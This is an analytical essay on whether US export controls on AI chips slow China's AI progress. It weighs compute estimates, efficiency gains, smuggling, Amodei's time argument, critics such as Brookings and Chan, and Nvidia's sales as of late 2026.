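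Harithas, in his CSIS essay, is less sure that national chip totals are decisive. He estimates that at the end of 2025 the United States had 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million, with a wider gap in computing power. Yet he thinks China could still build clusters of 100,000 chips, and later perhaps several hundred thousand, for one favoured laboratory. If so, the controls would bind only once a single model requires millions of chips.

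Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. The lag formula gives that result if the leader's effective compute grows between 3-fold and 10-fold a year. At the 15-fold growth in the earlier baseline, the same advantage gives a lead of ten months, and tripling the advantage adds only five more. So for this aim, the spread of efficiency gains favours controls, but rapid progress limits how many months controls can add.

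### Denying a capability

If the aim is to keep a rival below a fixed level of capability, the access effect matters most, and it works against the controls. Suppose a rival loses two thirds of its chips and cannot replace them. If efficiency triples every year, the rival still reaches any given level, but 12 months later than it otherwise would. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the delay is under six months.

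Hampton calls algorithmic progress "a potential hole in chip bans" for this reason. He uses a threshold from the US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, as a stand-in for a dangerous level of capability. He writes that China might reach the equivalent within a few years without advanced chips. DeepSeek's V3 run, which took about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or a twenty-seventh of the threshold, allows a rough check. If efficiency triples each year, a run of that size in October 2026 would match a threshold run with 2023 methods. The 2026 run would need about 2,000 H800s for two months.

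Some supporters of the controls accept this. The Foundation for American Innovation expects models at the level of the 2024 frontier to "diffuse by default" and thinks any attempt to license their release would probably fail. It recommends defences against misuse instead.

Open weights make it even harder to deny access to AI capabilities, since someone who downloads a model needs no chips to train it. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* therefore treats the spread of Chinese open models as a separate problem from China's own progress. It supports stronger controls to slow that progress, but recommends responding to open models by keeping them out of critical American systems and funding research into hidden backdoors.

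Controls can still restrict a capability that takes many chips to use, such as running large numbers of automated researchers, but they do little to stop one person who wants instructions for a weapon.

### Buying time

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (29 January 2025), Amodei argued for controls as a way to gain an advantage during a particular period. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. If China could, he feared it would direct more of its talent and money to military uses and take the lead overall.

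Amodei guessed that the cost of a given level of AI was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the chips required would have enough after 20 months, so the controls on their own would delay China by a year or two. He concedes that the American monopoly might not last, but suggests that AI systems could help to build better ones and so turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. The evidence for this is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the help researchers get from AI is growing but still too small for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

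By late 2026, some of Amodei's other expectations looked wrong. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of chips but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. These were worth about $13 billion at Amodei's price of about $1 billion for 50,000 Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, cites a federal indictment that alleges a single scheme worth $2.5 billion. Amodei also expected that several companies would be able to build good reasoning models only for a short time, but Chinese laboratories were still releasing them in 2026. His central question was whether China would get millions of chips. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents suggests that it did, but many companies share them and a large fraction were smuggled or rented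 abroad.

Anthropic still makes the argument from time. In a May 2026 paper quoted by lcbackerblog (2026), it warns that the United States and its allies have "only a limited period of time" to set the terms of the competition. Tarun Chhabra, speaking for Anthropic in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, called hardware "our advantage for the next several years" and objected to American chips helping Chinese data centres compete with American companies.

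That second reason is commercial. Anthropic gains from the controls because they hamper competitors that sell similar models for much less and reduce the number of bidders for the chips it needs. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the controls, predicts that lifting them would raise chip prices for American companies. The Atlantic Council notes that the race with China gives AI companies a profitable reason to amass chips. This doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong, but it is a reason to check his figures against other people's.

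### The case against the controls

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day as Amodei's essay, reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress because Chinese engineers are learning to use limited compute more efficiently, and that overly broad rules cost American companies sales while doing little for American leadership. A later Brookings commentary, *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire*, repeats the warning about leadership. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have limited Chinese compute but argues that laboratories are adapting. Azhar and Petrovic make the charge in the English title of their essay, *Inside the Chinese AI Labs Where America's AI Controls Created Its Toughest Competition*.

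These critics claim both that the controls do not work and that they do harm. If the aim was to deny China a capability, the success of Chinese models is fair evidence that the controls do not work. There is little evidence that they do harm.

Jensen Huang had more influence on policy than any of them. As Nvidia's chief executive, he lobbied for years to sell advanced chips to China. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia 'no longer' shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*, the Trump administration refused his request to sell Blackwell chips but cleared the H200. Huang resigned in November 2026. A week later, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China but gave no reason.

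By then, Nvidia's direct sales to China were only about 2 percent of its revenue, or $2.4 billion in the third quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. It had more at stake in data centres elsewhere that serve Chinese customers. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the rules of November 2026 could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. That is roughly five or six times its annual direct sales to China at the third-quarter rate. Nvidia's interim chief executive replied that other customers were waiting for the chips, so total revenue would not suffer.

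### A country with other goals

Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that China mostly does not want what American laboratories want, although both camps usually assume it does. Some Chinese companies talk about artificial general intelligence, but in his view policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. They care about models that are cheap to run and widely used, and about robots and other machines, where China's manufacturing gives it an advantage.

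Releasing models with open weights supports this strategy. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chan cites Unitree, a Chinese company that made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, as a sign of China's capacity to build machines that use AI.

For goals like these, a good enough model matters more than the best one, so the substitution argument applies and a lag of some months does little harm. The controls still hurt, since a country that puts AI into every factory needs many chips to run it. Chan wants to keep the controls because he considers them useful when selective and thinks they have slowed China in the near term. But he would put most of the effort into American energy supply, open models and compute for university researchers.

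His account is also limited because policymakers' priorities can change quickly if AI turns out to decide military contests, and DeepSeek and Alibaba already say they want general intelligence. A government that plans for adoption may still regret having too few chips if it unexpectedly finds itself in an AI race.

### The near term and the long term

The controls may widen the compute gap now but help close it later, because they send Chinese buyers to Huawei. Chan thinks the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei and on lithography machines, followed by the chip controls of 2022 and 2023, pushed China to work much more urgently on making its own chips. He expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term and perhaps speed up Chinese chipmaking after that.

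Feith, a former US official now at the Hudson Institute, disagrees. He told the Senate banking committee in June 2026 that China built world-leading industries in solar panels, batteries, electric cars and high-speed rail without any comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance predates the chip rules. He argues that selling China chips would therefore subsidise that drive. His examples show that China needs no embargo to build an industry, but they also suggest that it may succeed in chips, in which case the controls would gain less time.

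The estimates available by late 2026 give each side something to cite.

| Estimate | Reported by | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's best chips could be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, up from 5 to 8 times | Feith | Controls hold China back |
| Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026 | Feith, from the Institute for Progress | Controls hold China back |
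| Chinese suppliers had 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025; Nvidia had 90 percent or more before 2023 | Chan | Domestic industry is growing |
| Cambricon, a Chinese chipmaker, plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026 | Chan | Domestic industry is growing |
| Chinese factories aim to raise advanced chip output from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one to two years | Chan, from Nikkei | Domestic industry is growing |

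Chinese suppliers can take over their home market while China's output falls further behind America's. Even the planned fivefold rise in China's wafer output might not narrow the gap. If American compute keeps growing 2.8-fold a year, it will grow nearly eightfold in two years, so China would gain ground only if it reached its target early or got more computing power from each wafer.

Whether the controls are worth imposing depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose they leave China with a third of the compute it would otherwise have, but the effort they provoke makes its annual growth factor for compute 25 percent larger. China would make up the loss after about five years. With a growth factor 10 percent larger, it would take more than 11 years, and with one 50 percent larger, less than three. Nobody has measured the real effect. Someone who shares Amodei's timeline would accept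 the controls in all three cases, while someone who expects competition over decades might accept them only in the 10 percent case.

Controls on chipmaking equipment limit how fast Huawei's suppliers can respond to the extra demand. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* finds that these restrictions have significantly slowed the growth of Chinese chipmaking. Chan agrees that manufacturing is the main bottleneck in the near term. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and must use older ones in several passes, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. According to a report he cites, a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

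Lifting the chip controls would not necessarily bring Chinese buyers back. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing held up most of the deliveries, which suggests it had already decided to support its own suppliers. Beijing's caution may be partly a result of the earlier controls, in which case lifting them now would not undo it.

### "DeepSeek succeeded, so the controls failed"

This inference was common in early 2025. It leaves out the chips DeepSeek already had and what the company, though successful, might have done with more. Just Security argues that with more chips DeepSeek could have trained a stronger model, made some of its discoveries earlier and served more users, whose payments would have helped fund the next model.

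In testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen, who studies AI policy at CSIS, sees some merit in the claim that the controls failed to restrain China's AI sector. But he rejects the claim that nobody needs large numbers of advanced chips to develop and serve strong models. Late rules and weak enforcement could have caused the controls to fail even without gains in algorithmic efficiency.

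The usual defence of the controls also has a gap. Amodei writes that they were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, but the 2022 rule required a licence for even a single H100. He also argues that DeepSeek was not much shorter of compute than American companies. If so, V3 is poor evidence of whether controls work, because they had barely begun to constrain DeepSeek.

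### "Efficiency helps everyone, so the controls work"

If efficiency multiplies compute, then a compute advantage is valuable, but it does not follow that the controls produced the advantage or will preserve it. Defenders of the controls often conclude from the multiplier claim alone that the controls succeed. Amodei comes close to this when he writes that it "makes no sense at all" to lift them because the technology has become more efficient, though he is right that efficiency alone is no reason to lift them.

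Higher American spending would have produced much of the compute gap even without export controls. Chan reports that the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, far more than Alibaba had budgeted. The gap widened after 2023, while Washington tightened its rules and American companies spent far more than before, and it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each contributed. Smuggled and rented chips then replaced some of the compute that China lost to the rules.

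The inference also leaves out the aim of the controls and their costs, such as lost sales and a stronger Huawei. The aim matters because an efficiency gain that both sides share, and that leaves the lead intact, still makes it harder to keep a rival from reaching a fixed level of capability.

To credit the controls with the gap, a defender must estimate how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. The Jefferies forecast of $44 billion to $62 billion in lost sales is a rough guide. If most of that reflects Chinese demand, Chinese companies were ready to pay for far more American compute than the new rules allow, and money was not their only limit. However, some of those sales would have gone to other customers in the five countries that now need licences, and the forecast does not include a figure for them.
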